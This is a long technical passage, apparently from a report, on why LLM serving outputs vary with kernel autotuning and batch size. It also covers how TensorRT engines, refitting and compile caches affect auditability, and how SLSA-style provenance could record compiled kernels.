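Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, prove a condition under which switching kernels cannot change the top-ranked token. Let γ be the top token's logit lead over the runner-up under one kernel, and let ε be the list of changes in the logits when another kernel is used. One token can gain on another by at most the largest entry in ε minus the smallest, so if that difference is less than γ, the top token stays the same. For example, if no logit changes by more than 0.28, a lead of more than 0.56 guarantees the same top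 token.

Most leads are larger than that. Wu and Xu recorded the first token that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, generated for each of 500 questions, and the median lead was 2.31. They compared five 16-bit set-ups that used fused attention, which combines the steps of attention in one kernel, with an FP32 reference. Every token that changed was among the 39 with a lead below 0.25. A test that averages over many prompts can easily miss such changes, even if some of them affect important decisions, such as whether to refuse a request.

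One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then repeated them under a load of six requests a second, generating 512 tokens for each. The two outputs for a request commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

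### Separating kernel choice from batch size

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from an experiment that did not change the tuning. Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

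He attributes the variation to batch size. A server processes waiting requests together, so the number of rows in its matrices depends on how busy it is. Kernels and libraries adapt to that number, for example by using split-K for small batches, which changes the order of addition. One user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server, although no information passes between their requests.

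Autotuning and batch size can both affect the output by changing the order of addition. A tuning result usually stays the same until the server tunes again, so outputs can differ between servers, or on one server after a restart. Batch size changes from moment to moment, even on a single server with a fixed set of files. The two effects combine if an operator has vLLM tune separate kernels for batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8, because the kernel used for a request may then depend on how many tokens the server is processing with it.

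Wu and Xu changed one factor at a time, using the same 500 questions. The third column shows the largest change in any logit, averaged over the questions.

| What changed | Number format | Largest logit change | First token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention implementation | FP32 | 0.00006 | 0 of 500 |
| Attention implementation | BF16 | 2.08 | 40 of 500 |
| Serving software | BF16 | 0.28 | 5 of 500 |
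| Batch size, from 1 to 50 | BF16 | 0.28 | 5 of 500 |

The attention rows compare a textbook version with a fused kernel. In BF16, the textbook version also rounds an intermediate matrix that the fused kernel keeps in FP32, so the 40 changed tokens reflect this extra rounding as well as the reordering of sums. An autotuner that chooses between tile sizes of one kernel probably causes a change closer to the one in the batch-size row. None of these studies measured how often retuning alone changes a token in a language model, the figure an auditor would most want. To confirm that a fixed set-up is repeatable, Wu and Xu reran 25 of the prompts in each of nine configurations, and every configuration reproduced its own logits exactly.

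Small numerical differences have more chances to change the output when answers are longer. Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of GPU type (NVIDIA's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, more than 90 percent of the answers to a set of 500 mathematics problems differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

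The same model's accuracy on those 500 problems varied little across the 12 configurations, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On a contest with only 30 problems, the standard deviation was about nine points. NVIDIA's description of the effect as very small is reasonable on average for most users. But it is of little help to an auditor who reruns a request and compares the text, because a mismatch could come from a replaced model, a retuned kernel or heavier server load.

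### Fixing the choice of kernel

The simplest way to avoid noisy choices is not to tune, which is vLLM's default for the kernels that torch.compile generates. In the multiplication above, this would mean using the library routine, which takes 23 percent longer. AMD's Primus training software has a deterministic mode that switches off both autotuning and torch.compile, according to the settings listed in AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*.

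An operator can keep the speed by tuning once and reusing the result. drisspg recommends letting the autotuner search during development, then passing the winning settings to FlexAttention in production through the `kernel_options` argument. The choice then appears in the program's source code, where a reviewer can see it and a signature can cover it. Copying vLLM's compile cache to other servers has a similar effect, but the choice is harder to find in the cache.

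TensorRT's equivalent is a timing cache, a file of earlier measurements. When the builder needs a kernel's time, it runs the kernel only if the file has no entry for it. In a 2023 guide to deployment on PCs, NVIDIA recommended shipping a filled cache with an application, since the file is usually no more than a few megabytes. The customer's machine can then build the engine on its CPU alone, however busy the GPU is. Each GPU model should ideally have its own cache, although NVIDIA allows chips of the same architecture to share one.

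Builds that use a timing cache repeat the choices recorded in it, including poor ones made on a busy GPU. TensorRT also has an editable timing cache, which lets a developer force the builder to use a particular implementation for a layer, regardless of the measurements. NVIDIA presents this as the way to get the same kernels from build to build. It also makes the cache file an input to the build, and anyone who can change that file can change the engine's kernels without changing the model or the compiler.

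PyTorch Inductor's deterministic mode (`torch._inductor.config.deterministic`) needs no saved file, and it removed the variation in both the developers' test and drisspg's. It applies only to choices that Inductor makes, so a server may still switch between separately written attention libraries. PyTorch does not guarantee that its different attention implementations give bit-identical results.

### Making each answer independent of the batch

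A server can give different answers as its load changes, even when its kernels are pinned. For example, a built TensorRT engine normally returns the same output for the same input, but NVIDIA warns that the output may change if the input moves to another position in the batch or has different neighbours. A build option called distributive independence removes this dependence on position and neighbouring inputs for layers that support it. The option can slow the engine down, and it rules out separate sets of kernels for different ranges of input size.

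Thinking Machines' solution for language models is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each token in the same order however many other tokens are in the batch. For matrix multiplication, the easiest method is to compile one configuration and use it for every batch size, although the kernel is then not tuned to each size. Attention is harder because the server may process a long prompt in several pieces, and the order has to be the same however the prompt is divided. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

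The slowdown from deterministic kernels depends heavily on the code. In Thinking Machines' test, an ordinary vLLM server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with an improved attention kernel took 42. Matrix multiplication alone was about 20 percent slower than with cuBLAS. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger loss for the same family of kernels on one of Llama's multiplications, from a peak of 527 trillion operations a second to 194. The batch-invariant kernel did not use split-K or some newer hardware features that cuBLAS uses, so better engineering could recover part of the loss.

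Gond and colleagues also object that a single request for a deterministic answer slows the whole batch. In their test of SGLang, 11 simultaneous requests produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to about 415. Their own system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the fast kernels and then recalculates them in windows of a fixed size. The recalculation is repeatable because most GPU kernels add in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. If the two results differ, the server discards the tokens from the first mismatch onward and continues from the last token that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction. Requests that do not need a deterministic answer can skip the check.

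Another approach is to use higher precision, so that the order of addition can still vary but matters less. Running everything in FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in BF16 and converting them to FP32 just before each multiplication, which needs 34 percent less memory than full FP32. With this method, fewer than 3.4 percent of answers differed between configurations. This is close to the full FP32 result, but an auditor who requires exact matches would still have to explain the remaining differences.

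### How deterministic are the deterministic modes?

vLLM and SGLang now both have deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them on an NVIDIA H200 with two models. They varied the batch, the way the server divided a prompt, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. They also compared the logits from generating an answer one token at a time with those from reading the same text in one go. For each configuration, they checked 784 pairs of logits for exact equality.

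With Llama3.1-8B, vLLM's mode matched every time. SGLang's did too with one attention library, but with its Triton attention kernels, only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and reading matched. With Gemma3-4B, both servers' modes had mismatches in every kind of test. Qin and colleagues traced some of these to kernel selection. In one attention library, the longest sequence in the batch determined whether a certain kind of masking was needed, which also changed the kernel's tiles. One user's long prompt could therefore change the kernel that processed another user's request, even without autotuning. The mismatches are not necessarily bugs, since a mode may suit its intended purpose without covering every variation.

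Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server that fixes its kernels and their settings at startup according to the model and hardware. If it needs a configuration that is not on its list, it stops with an error instead of tuning a new one. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and the researchers support this result with machine-checked proofs about its scheduler and kernels. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic modes, but it was slower than SGLang in deterministic mode and slower than both servers in normal mode.

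The guarantee covers only one fixed configuration, so two servers that differ in kernel settings, compiler version, number format or GPU type can each be repeatable and still give different outputs for the same input. It also does not show that the outputs are correct. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that always returned zeros would be deterministic too.

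## What is in a TensorRT engine, and who should build it?

TensorRT compiles and tunes a model in advance and saves the result as a single file, called an engine or a plan. A single file is easier to attest than code that appears in several cache directories while a server starts, because someone can hash it, sign it and copy it to other machines. By default, an engine is specific to the type of GPU it was built on. The operator must therefore choose which machine builds the engine, and that choice determines whether anyone can sign it before it reaches a server.

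### From a model to an engine

In the build phase, TensorRT's builder reads the model, often from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for neural networks. It picks a kernel for each layer by timing the candidates, then writes the engine. It also generates some of the candidates itself. According to NVIDIA's API reference, *TensorRT 11.1.0*, convolution kernels that rely on just-in-time compilation are enabled by default.

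In the runtime phase, a separate component called the runtime loads the engine into the serving program and executes it. The program no longer needs the builder or the original model, so the two phases can run on different machines.

| Part | Does the engine contain it? |
|---|---|
| Model graph | Yes |
| Compiled GPU kernels | Yes |
| Weights | Nearly all, unless the developer strips them out |
| TensorRT version and GPU properties | Yes |
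| References to plugins | If the model uses plugins |
| Plugin code | Only if the developer packages it |
| Copy of the runtime library | By default in version-compatible engines |

A plugin is a custom layer that a developer writes when TensorRT lacks a suitable one. As NVIDIA's *Extending TensorRT with Custom Layers* explains, the engine stores the plugin's name, version, namespace and settings. When TensorRT loads the engine, it uses the first three as identifiers to find a matching plugin among those registered in the serving program, then runs that plugin's code. If someone replaces the plugin library with another that uses the same identifiers, the engine's hash stays the same. An auditor therefore also needs a hash of each plugin library, or a signed image that contains the libraries.

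### Why the engine's hash matches nothing approved earlier

An auditor who has approved a weight file and a container image cannot use either to recognise the engine. The engine's hash differs from the weight file's because the engine also contains a graph and kernels. Comparing the engine's weights with those in the approved file may not work either, since the builder can change their values.

For example, TensorRT can combine a convolution with the batch normalisation after it, which rescales and shifts each channel of the convolution's output. If the convolution computes wx + b, and the normalisation multiplies by s and adds t, the result is s(wx + b) + t = (sw)x + (sb + t). One convolution with weight sw and offset sb + t can therefore replace both steps. If the original weight is 0.5 and the scale is 1.2, the new weight is 0.6, and the original 0.5 need not appear anywhere in the engine.

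The image's signature covers the builder, if the image includes one, but not an engine that the builder writes later. The auditor can't rely on rebuilding the engine and comparing hashes, because timing noise may change which kernels the builder selects. To link an engine to the approved weights, the auditor needs a record, made at build time, of which weight file the builder read.

### Which machines will load an engine?

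By default, NVIDIA guarantees that an engine will work only with the operating system, CPU architecture, GPU model and TensorRT version used to build it. The GPU model matters because the file contains machine code only for the kernels the builder selected, and the TensorRT version matters because the engine also relies on code in the runtime library.

The checks at load time are looser than this guarantee. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, TensorRT rejects an engine if any part of the version differs, down to the build number, or if the engine was built for a different compute capability (NVIDIA's version number for the features of a GPU architecture). TensorRT only warns about differences in memory bus width, cache size, shared memory, texture alignment or the number of multiprocessors (the GPU's cores), and about a switch between an integrated and a discrete GPU.

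Suppose a fleet has four types of GPU: the A100 (compute capability 8.0), the L4 and the L40S (both 8.9), and the H100 (9.0). An engine built on an A100 will not load on an H100. An engine built on an L40S can load on an L4 with a warning, although the builder tuned it for a much larger chip. Loading may still fail if the engine needs more than the L4's 24 GB of memory, half of what the L40S has.

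NVIDIA suggests sharing engines between GPU models when operators cannot build for every GPU. An engine built on an RTX 4080 can run on an RTX 4090, and one built on an RTX 4060 can run on an RTX 4070, usually with only a small loss of speed. So a successful load does not prove that the engine was built on the same model of GPU. It also does not show who built the engine, because TensorRT compares the machine with values recorded in the engine file itself.

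### What wider compatibility costs

Two build settings let one engine run on more types of GPU. `kSAME_COMPUTE_CAPABILITY` covers all GPUs with the builder's compute capability, such as the L4 and L40S. `kAMPERE_PLUS` covers Ampere, the A100's architecture, and all later architectures.

In hardware-compatibility mode, the builder rejects kernels that use instructions specific to one architecture or need more shared memory than some of the target GPUs have, and these may be the fastest kernels available. The slowdown depends on the network and the input sizes, so an operator has to measure it. NVIDIA says the same-capability setting generally performs better than `kAMPERE_PLUS` and allows newer features such as the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats FP8 and FP4. `kAMPERE_PLUS` may therefore be unsuitable for a model that depends on those formats.

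TensorRT 11.5.0 extended `kAMPERE_PLUS` to ARM Linux servers, including those based on NVIDIA's GH200 and Grace Blackwell chips, according to NVIDIA's release announcement. An engine still depends on the CPU architecture, so a fleet that mixes ARM and x86 servers needs at least two engines, whatever GPUs it has.

A separate setting makes an engine work with later versions of TensorRT. The builder then uses only operations in the "lean runtime", a smaller version of the runtime library, and by default puts a copy in the engine. A newer TensorRT uses that copy to run the rest of the file. These engines can be slower, and an older TensorRT cannot load an engine from a newer one. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about how far the compatibility extends. The compatibility guide says that TensorRT 11 can run engines from TensorRT 10, while the *Support Matrix* limits compatibility to releases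 with the same major version.

### Loading an engine means running its code

NVIDIA warns that loading an engine from an untrusted source amounts to running unknown machine code on both the GPU and the CPU, and nothing in the file format confines that code. Applications should load only engines that the operator built or received over a trusted, authenticated channel, never engines from user uploads or the public internet. For servers shared by several customers, NVIDIA recommends building the engine on a trusted host and sending it over a signed, integrity-checked transport.

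An audit needs more than a record of a secure transfer, because an engine may stay on a server's disk for months after it arrives, and the record does not show that the file is still the same. A signature stored with the engine lets the server check the file before every load. A build attestation could add which model, builder and settings produced the engine.

TensorRT loads an engine that contains CPU code (an embedded runtime or packaged plugins) only if the application has called `setEngineHostCodeAllowed(true)`. The equivalent property in TensorRT for RTX, a related product for PCs, is off by default, according to NVIDIA's Python reference.

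The permission does not verify anything about the code, although it is easy to mistake for a security check. It applies to a runtime object, so a program that enables it for one trusted engine also enables it for any other engine loaded through the same object. Leaving it off keeps out embedded CPU libraries, but the engine's kernels still run on the GPU, and NVIDIA does not exempt this case from its warning about untrusted engines.

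An auditor who lists the shared libraries on disk may miss a runtime embedded in the engine, because TensorRT can load it directly from memory on Linux kernels 3.17 and later. The model then runs on the embedded runtime rather than the one in the signed image.

Developers can avoid this by setting `kEXCLUDE_LEAN_RUNTIME` when they build the engine and shipping the lean runtime as an ordinary file. If that file is in the container image, the image's digest covers it. Loading the library brings native code into the process, so NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine* advises using an absolute path that untrusted users cannot write to.

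### Supplying a fleet with four types of GPU

Suppose the fleet described above has 100 servers of each type, all with x86 processors. The operator could let every server build its own engine, build one engine per GPU type on central machines, or ship a single `kAMPERE_PLUS` engine.

| Arrangement | Different engines | What a signature made before deployment covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
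| Build on each server | Up to 400 | The builder in the image, but no engine | 400 builds |
| Build centrally for each type | 4 | Each complete engine | A trusted build machine for each GPU type |
| Ship one compatible engine | 1 | The complete engine | Slower kernels |

Building the engine on each server tunes it to that machine and requires no advance knowledge of the hardware. But every server needs the builder and the source model, and an engine for a large model can take minutes to hours to build, according to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*. Timing noise can also make the engines differ, so the auditor may find 400 different hashes and no approved value to compare them with. Each server could sign its own engine, but the signature would be only as trustworthy as that server.

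With central builds, the publisher can sign each engine and attach a build attestation, as with any other release artifact, and each server can compare its engine with one of four approved hashes. However, a compromised build machine could send a malicious engine with a valid signature to 100 servers. Still, four dedicated build machines are easier to isolate and monitor than 400 servers that also handle customers' requests. The operator also has to rebuild all four engines for each TensorRT upgrade, unless the engines are version-compatible.

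Builders also need to control the inputs to their build machines, including any timing cache. By default, TensorRT stores just-in-time compiled code in that cache along with timing measurements, according to NVIDIA's reference. A timing cache from an unknown source may therefore contain unknown code, and a build record should include the cache's hash. Setting `kDISABLE_COMPILATION_CACHE` keeps the compiled code out of the cache.

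A single compatible engine is the easiest to audit, because its hash should be the same on all 400 servers. If the broadest setting is too slow, the operator can build three engines, one shared by the L4 and L40S and one each for the A100 and H100. An engine's signature also covers the runtime library if the engine includes a copy of it. A separate runtime file needs its own signature or a place in the signed image.

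An operator who controls the fleet and needs evidence of what it runs is usually best off building engines centrally, and using compatible engines wherever tests show little loss of speed. Building on the server makes more sense for software that customers install on hardware the developer cannot predict.

### Keeping the weights out of the engine

Building engines centrally increases the storage needed for weights, because each complete engine contains its own copy. An 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format takes up about 16 GB, so four complete engines need about 64 GB. These copies, which may be altered, also replace the approved weight file in the deployment.

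TensorRT can avoid both problems by refitting, which puts new weights into an existing engine without another build. The developer has to enable refitting when building the engine. With the additional flag `kSTRIP_PLAN`, the builder leaves the refittable weights out of the file. The server loads the small engine, fills in the weights from the original model and can save the completed engine. In the example, the operator would distribute four small engines and one weight file.

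This helps provenance because the weight file keeps the hash that the auditor approved, and a signature on each stripped engine covers the compiled code. The server can verify both files before combining them. If it saves the completed engine, that file has a new hash, which neither the auditor's approval nor the signature covers. The server then has to record the new hash or combine the verified files again every time it starts.

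The server should check the weight file's hash before refitting an engine, because TensorRT may not detect the wrong weights. The refitting function requires replacement weights to have the same count, data type and layout as the originals, and a fine-tuned copy of a model normally meets these conditions. By default, a stripped engine uses the mode `kREFIT_IDENTICAL`, in which the builder optimises on the assumption that the weights will be the same as those used in the build. If they differ, the engine's behaviour is undefined, according to NVIDIA's reference.

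A stripped engine may also retain some of the model's constants, because the builder keeps values that it needs for its optimisations. For instance, it can combine GELU, a common activation function, with the convolution before it in a single kernel that contains GELU's coefficients. It could not combine them if those coefficients had to be refittable. Weights and code are therefore less completely separated than in vLLM, where the compiled code takes the weights as inputs.

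Developers can separate the weights from the build more cleanly with null placeholders, which TensorRT 11.3.0 introduced to save memory during builds. A placeholder specifies only the type and number of the missing weights, and the server must supply the values before using the engine. For layers that support this, such as convolutions and matrix multiplications, the builder never receives the weights and so cannot embed them. A company could therefore have a separate team build engines for a confidential model without giving that team the model's main weights.

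The more general mode, `kREFIT`, lets a program replace the weights with different ones, even in an engine already in memory. The program has to pause inference during the change. Afterwards, the engine behaves as if the builder had used the new weights. A signature check at start-up therefore cannot show which weights the engine is using later. An audit would need a log of every refit with the hash of the weights supplied.

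### Torch-TensorRT's engine cache

Torch-TensorRT, which lets PyTorch programs use TensorRT, makes refitting routine. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* describes refitting as typically 80 to 95 percent faster than a full rebuild. One use is switching between LoRA adapters, small sets of changes that adapt a model to a task. A wrapper called `MutableTorchTensorRTModule` detects when a program changes the weights and refits the engine automatically, so a reviewer may find no explicit refitting step in the program's own code.

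Refitting also lets models share engines. Before building an engine, Torch-TensorRT sets all the model's named parameters to zero and hashes the resulting graph. If the cache already has an engine under that hash, Torch-TensorRT loads it and copies in the current weights. Otherwise, it builds a new engine and can save it to the cache. An approved model and an unapproved fine-tuned version of it can therefore have the same cache key, so an auditor cannot tell from the key which one the server is running.

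The key does not identify the engine's contents either. By default, PyTorch's design stores each engine as `engine.bin` in a directory named after the graph's hash, under `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache`. As in vLLM's cache, the directory's name would not change if someone altered the file. Under NVIDIA's trust rule, anyone who can write to the cache must be trusted as much as someone who can install software on the server.

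Operators can replace the local directory with their own storage; PyTorch's example is Amazon S3. One server can then build an engine that many others load, which saves time but makes the shared cache a distribution channel for executable code. An operator could sign each engine when saving it and verify the signature before loading it. The local cache deletes the least recently used engines when it reaches its size limit, so an audit also needs a lasting record of engine hashes.

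### TensorRT for RTX compiles on the user's machine

TensorRT for RTX, for PCs and workstations with NVIDIA's RTX graphics cards, instead splits the build into two steps. As NVIDIA's *How TensorRT-RTX Works* explains, a developer first builds a portable engine, without needing a GPU. The runtime on the user's machine then compiles kernels for that machine's GPU. The two steps together typically take less than 30 seconds, according to NVIDIA's product documentation.

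By default, one such engine supports RTX cards from Ampere onwards. Unlike a `kAMPERE_PLUS` engine, it can use kernels specialised for each card, because the final compilation happens on the user's machine. The developer's signature therefore covers the portable engine and its weights, but not the machine code that the user's GPU runs. NVIDIA applies the same trust rule to these engines as to ordinary TensorRT engines.

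A new input shape can trigger more compilation after the program has started, and the runtime may first use a general kernel while it compiles a specialised one in the background. NVIDIA promotes this as "adaptive inference", in which the engine improves as the runtime adapts to the patterns of the workload. An inventory taken after the first request could therefore soon be out of date. Developers can turn off the specialised kernels for varying shapes, with some loss of speed, but the runtime still has to compile the general ones.

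A runtime cache can save the compiled kernels for the next start. A developer might ship a cache that someone has already checked, but the program may not use it. NVIDIA's *Working with Runtime Cache* explains that if the cache fails a compatibility check, for example because of its CUDA version, the runtime compiles the kernels again without raising an error. The only signs may be a slower first run and an entry in the log.

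## What would provenance for a compiled kernel have to record?

Compiling kernels on a server counts as a build under SLSA's definition, which does not depend on where the process runs. The specification accepts even an individual's workstation as a build platform, and a build's inputs may include temporary output from an earlier build, such as a graph or a generated source file. The definition also covers much smaller changes than compiling a kernel. For example, if the Go module proxy repackages a source repository as an archive, that is a build, and the proxy should supply provenance for the archive.

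Provenance is useful even for a kernel compiled and run on one machine, because the auditor of a model server did not start the build and does not know what went into it. SLSA is meant to protect software on its way from a producer to a consumer, and it tolerates Level 0 for unit tests, but the developer who runs a unit test already knows what is in the build. Operators also copy compile caches between servers, so kernels do not always stay on the machine that compiled them.

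Compilation on a server normally leaves no signed record. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a compiled model keeps the original's name, such as "Llama-3 70B checkpoint", although it is a different artifact and may produce different numerical results. They find that current serving software only partly records which model a compiled model came from.

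The table compares an ordinary image build with compilation at start-up, using SLSA's terms.

| SLSA's term | Building a container image | Compiling kernels at start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | The project that wants the image | The operator who starts the server |
| Control plane | The build service | Usually none |
| Build environment | A fresh virtual machine or container | The server process itself |
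| Outputs | The image | Wrapper code, launcher stubs and GPU binaries |
| Provenance | A statement signed by the build service | Usually none |

### A statement for one kernel

The example below is a possible statement for the kernel that autotuning selected in vLLM's log. The field names come from SLSA, but the values are invented and the hashes shortened. It leaves out two fixed strings that identify the format.

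```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "triton_mm_4.cubin", "digest": { "sha256": "5b1e..." } }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "urn:example:inductor-triton-kernel:v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "model": "Llama-3.2-1B",
        "inputShapes": ["8x2048", "2048x3072"],
        "gpu": "NVIDIA H100",
        "autotune": true,
        "serverConfig": "production/llama.yaml"
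      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "serving image", "digest": { "sha256": "c07a..." } },
        { "name": "model configuration", "digest": { "sha256": "91d4..." } },
        { "name": "production/llama.yaml", "digest": { "sha256": "e2f8..." } },
        { "name": "Triton compiler", "digest": { "sha256": "30bc..." } },
        { "name": "GPU driver", "digest": { "sha256": "a6d9..." } }
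      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "urn:example:kernel-build-service:v1" },
      "metadata": {
        "invocationId": "compile-000417",
        "startedOn": "2026-12-01T09:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-12-01T09:00:10Z"
      },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "autotuning-results.json", "digest": { "sha256": "7f35..." } }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The file name in the subject field is only a label for the hash. The field is a list, so one statement could cover everything that one cold start creates, including the wrapper and the launcher stubs. Separate statements are more practical if servers share kernels through a cache, because each kernel's record can then be shared along with it.

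A verifier needs the build type to interpret the rest of the provenance. The build type is an identifier that should lead to documentation of the build process, including what every parameter means and how to start the same build again. Someone would have to write this documentation for Inductor and Triton. It should cover anything that is the same in every compilation, such as the order of Triton's steps, so that individual statements can omit it.

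The external parameters are the values a verifier has to check, and an ordinary program may need very few. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026), a paper about their build tool of that name, includes a sample statement with only two, a repository and a branch, for a Rust program. A kernel needs more, because the model's repository does not determine the batch size or the GPU.

Many other server settings affect compilation, including vLLM's `--compilation-config` option and the environment variable that lets Triton substitute kernels. SLSA Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters, and checking dozens of settings for every kernel would be laborious. SLSA recommends moving such settings into a version-controlled file. In the sample, `serverConfig` names the file and the dependencies include its hash, so a verifier can check that hash against an approved one instead of checking each setting.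 This works only if the server ignores settings from anywhere else, and passwords and API keys must stay out of the file.

If a kernel compiles only when a request needs it, the shapes it is compiled for may depend on the length of a customer's prompt, so the customer influences the build. SLSA lets a verifier accept a range of values if every value in the range is safe, so the operator could approve all batch sizes up to the server's limit.

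The serving image's hash already covers the compiler, but listing the compiler as a separate dependency lets the operator find every kernel that a faulty version produced. The model weights are not listed because the code Inductor generates does not contain them. A statement for a TensorRT engine, which does contain weights, would have to list the weight file.

The driver is outside the image and easy to miss. Cesarano and Monperrus mapped the dependencies of 48 open-source projects and found 11,508 packages, but their map omits GPU drivers, which package managers do not list. SLSA counts any artifact in the build environment that can influence the output as a build dependency. The driver in the sample meets that definition because it ran the candidates while the autotuner timed them, although it compiles nothing, since Triton's own assembler produces the cubin. Even a Level 3 statement may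 omit dependencies, so an auditor who wants the driver's hash has to ask for it.

The provenance lists the timing results as a by-product. SLSA reserves that field mainly for files that may be useful later and are hard to reproduce, and advises against listing every intermediate file. The kernel's PTX is usually easy to regenerate from the same inputs, but a second timing run would give slightly different numbers. The timing results also show why the server chose this kernel over another that was almost as fast. If the file also contains the chosen kernel's tile sizes and other settings, someone can recompile it without repeating the autotuning.

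On a later start, the server may read these results from disk and skip the tuning. The results then help determine which kernel the compiler produces, so the provenance statement for that build should list them under resolved dependencies.

### Who may sign the record?

It would be most convenient for the server to generate such a statement, since it already has the information. A statement generated this way is enough for Level 1 and would help an operator catch mistakes, such as a server that compiled with last month's settings.

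A record that the server writes about its own compilation would not reach SLSA Level 2, even with a valid signature. From that level on, SLSA requires the control plane to generate the provenance and to prevent the tenant from tampering with it. In a server that compiles for itself, one process runs the tenant's code, calls the compiler and writes the record. Whoever controls that process can compile one source file and name another in the record. SLSA describes the same attack on an ordinary build worker, which builds from a malicious repository and then claims the official one as its source. SLSA does not discuss compilation on model servers, so applying the requirement to them is an inference from its general rules.

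SLSA lets the tenant report the hash of the output. Under SLSA, a false hash is not considered a problem, because any build could produce a given file by copying it, and a verifier will still reject a statement with the wrong source or parameters. At Level 2, the tenant may also supply the list of dependencies. An operator could therefore run a small service outside the container that receives the settings, starts the compilation and signs a statement. The service would record the settings itself and accept the binary's hash from the compiler process.

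Under this arrangement, if an attacker has taken over the compiler process, the service would sign the hash of a malicious kernel alongside valid settings. Level 3 is meant to prevent such tampering, but it requires a fresh environment, and a serving process that has been answering requests for days isn't one. The process also accepts requests over the network, and Level 3 forbids services that allow remote influence on a build unless the provenance captures every such interaction. Compilation would have to move to a separate job that starts clean, compiles and exits, either on a central machine or in an isolated compiler on the same machine as the serving process.

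A central platform could also send compilation jobs to the GPU servers, much as GitHub Actions sends jobs to companies' own machines, called "self-hosted runners". SLSA applies its requirements to whichever systems supply the contents of the provenance. If the central platform writes the whole statement and only calls the server for individual steps, the server does not have to meet any requirements. The statement could then qualify for Level 3 even though the compiler ran on an unprotected machine, so an auditor should ask where the compiler ran as well as who signed the statement.

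SLSA suggests that each self-hosted runner might have its own builder identity, because not every consumer trusts all of them. It also requires different identities for modes of operation that differ in security. If a fleet normally gets its kernels from a protected build service but compiles on the server when that service is down, a verifier needs separate identities to tell the fallback kernels from the others.

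Someone also has to check the statements, ideally before the GPU loads the kernel. A monitoring service could check them afterwards, but by then the server may have been running a bad kernel for hours.

An operator may not want to show the full statements to outsiders, since the shapes and operations in them can reveal the design of a confidential model. SLSA's verification summary attestation addresses this. A verifier that both sides trust checks the full statement against a policy, then signs a short statement giving the result and the SLSA level. Kettle, by Arko and Asad, lets a builder reveal single inputs. It hashes all the inputs, combines the hashes in pairs and hashes those, and repeats this until one hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. The builder can later prove that a particular compiler was among the inputs by publishing only the hashes along its path through the tree.

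### What if the kernel comes from a cache?

The sample describes a server start in which the compiler ran. On most later starts, the server finds the kernel in a cache, so the evidence depends on how the kernel got into the cache.

Level 3 forbids cache poisoning, in which one build puts a false entry into a cache that another build uses. In one of SLSA's examples, the cache key is only the hash of `auth.cc`, a source file that checks whether a user has permission to do something. An attacker compiles the file with an option that replaces the permission check with "true". The next build has the same source file, so it uses the attacker's entry, which gives every user permission. Including the compiler options in the key would have prevented this.

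In the other example, the key covers every input, but the attacker can write to the cache. The attacker notes the key of a legitimate build, compiles a malicious version and stores it under that key. As in vLLM's cache, the key describes only the inputs, so even a complete key doesn't protect against a substituted file. The key isn't secret either, because anyone with the same image, model and settings can calculate it.

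Under SLSA's rule, therefore, the key should cover all the inputs to the cached file, including the inputs used to make those inputs. Also, either only the control plane should be able to write to the cache, or every entry should have its own Level 3 provenance that corresponds to its key. Signing only the binary would not be enough, because an attacker could move a genuine kernel to the wrong key. The server might then load a kernel built for another shape or by an old compiler with a known fault.

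Autotuning makes it harder to satisfy SLSA's rule that a build's output must be identical whether or not the build uses the cache. A server that tunes again may choose different settings, so a fresh kernel can differ from the cached one without any attack. An operator could treat tuning and compilation as two builds. The first would output the chosen settings, and the second would take them as an input and compile only the kernel they specify. Compilation could then satisfy the rule, provided that the compiler always produces the same binary from the same inputs.

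Ordinary provenance does not show whether a file came from a cache. In SLSA's format, communication between a build and the platform's cache is "not captured directly in the provenance" but implied by the builder's identity. This is reasonable for a Level 3 platform, where the cache cannot change the result. A server that writes its own provenance statements offers no such guarantee and might list today's image, compiler and driver for a binary that another machine compiled a month ago with different ones. When a server finds a kernel in the cache, it should look up the original statement by the binary's hash rather than issue a new one.

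### Caches on one server

The local caches of vLLM and Triton do not meet the second part of the rule, because the process that runs the tenant's code can also write to them. The risk depends on how long the cache lasts and who else uses it. If a container deletes its cache when it stops, an attacker who can alter the cache can probably also alter the running server, and so gains little from altering the cache. A cache directory on the host is riskier because it outlives the container, so one compromised run can affect the next. PyTorch normally keeps a separate directory for each user name, but as Ulgen and Larsen explain in *Compile Time Caching Configuration*, an operator can set `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` to share one directory between users.

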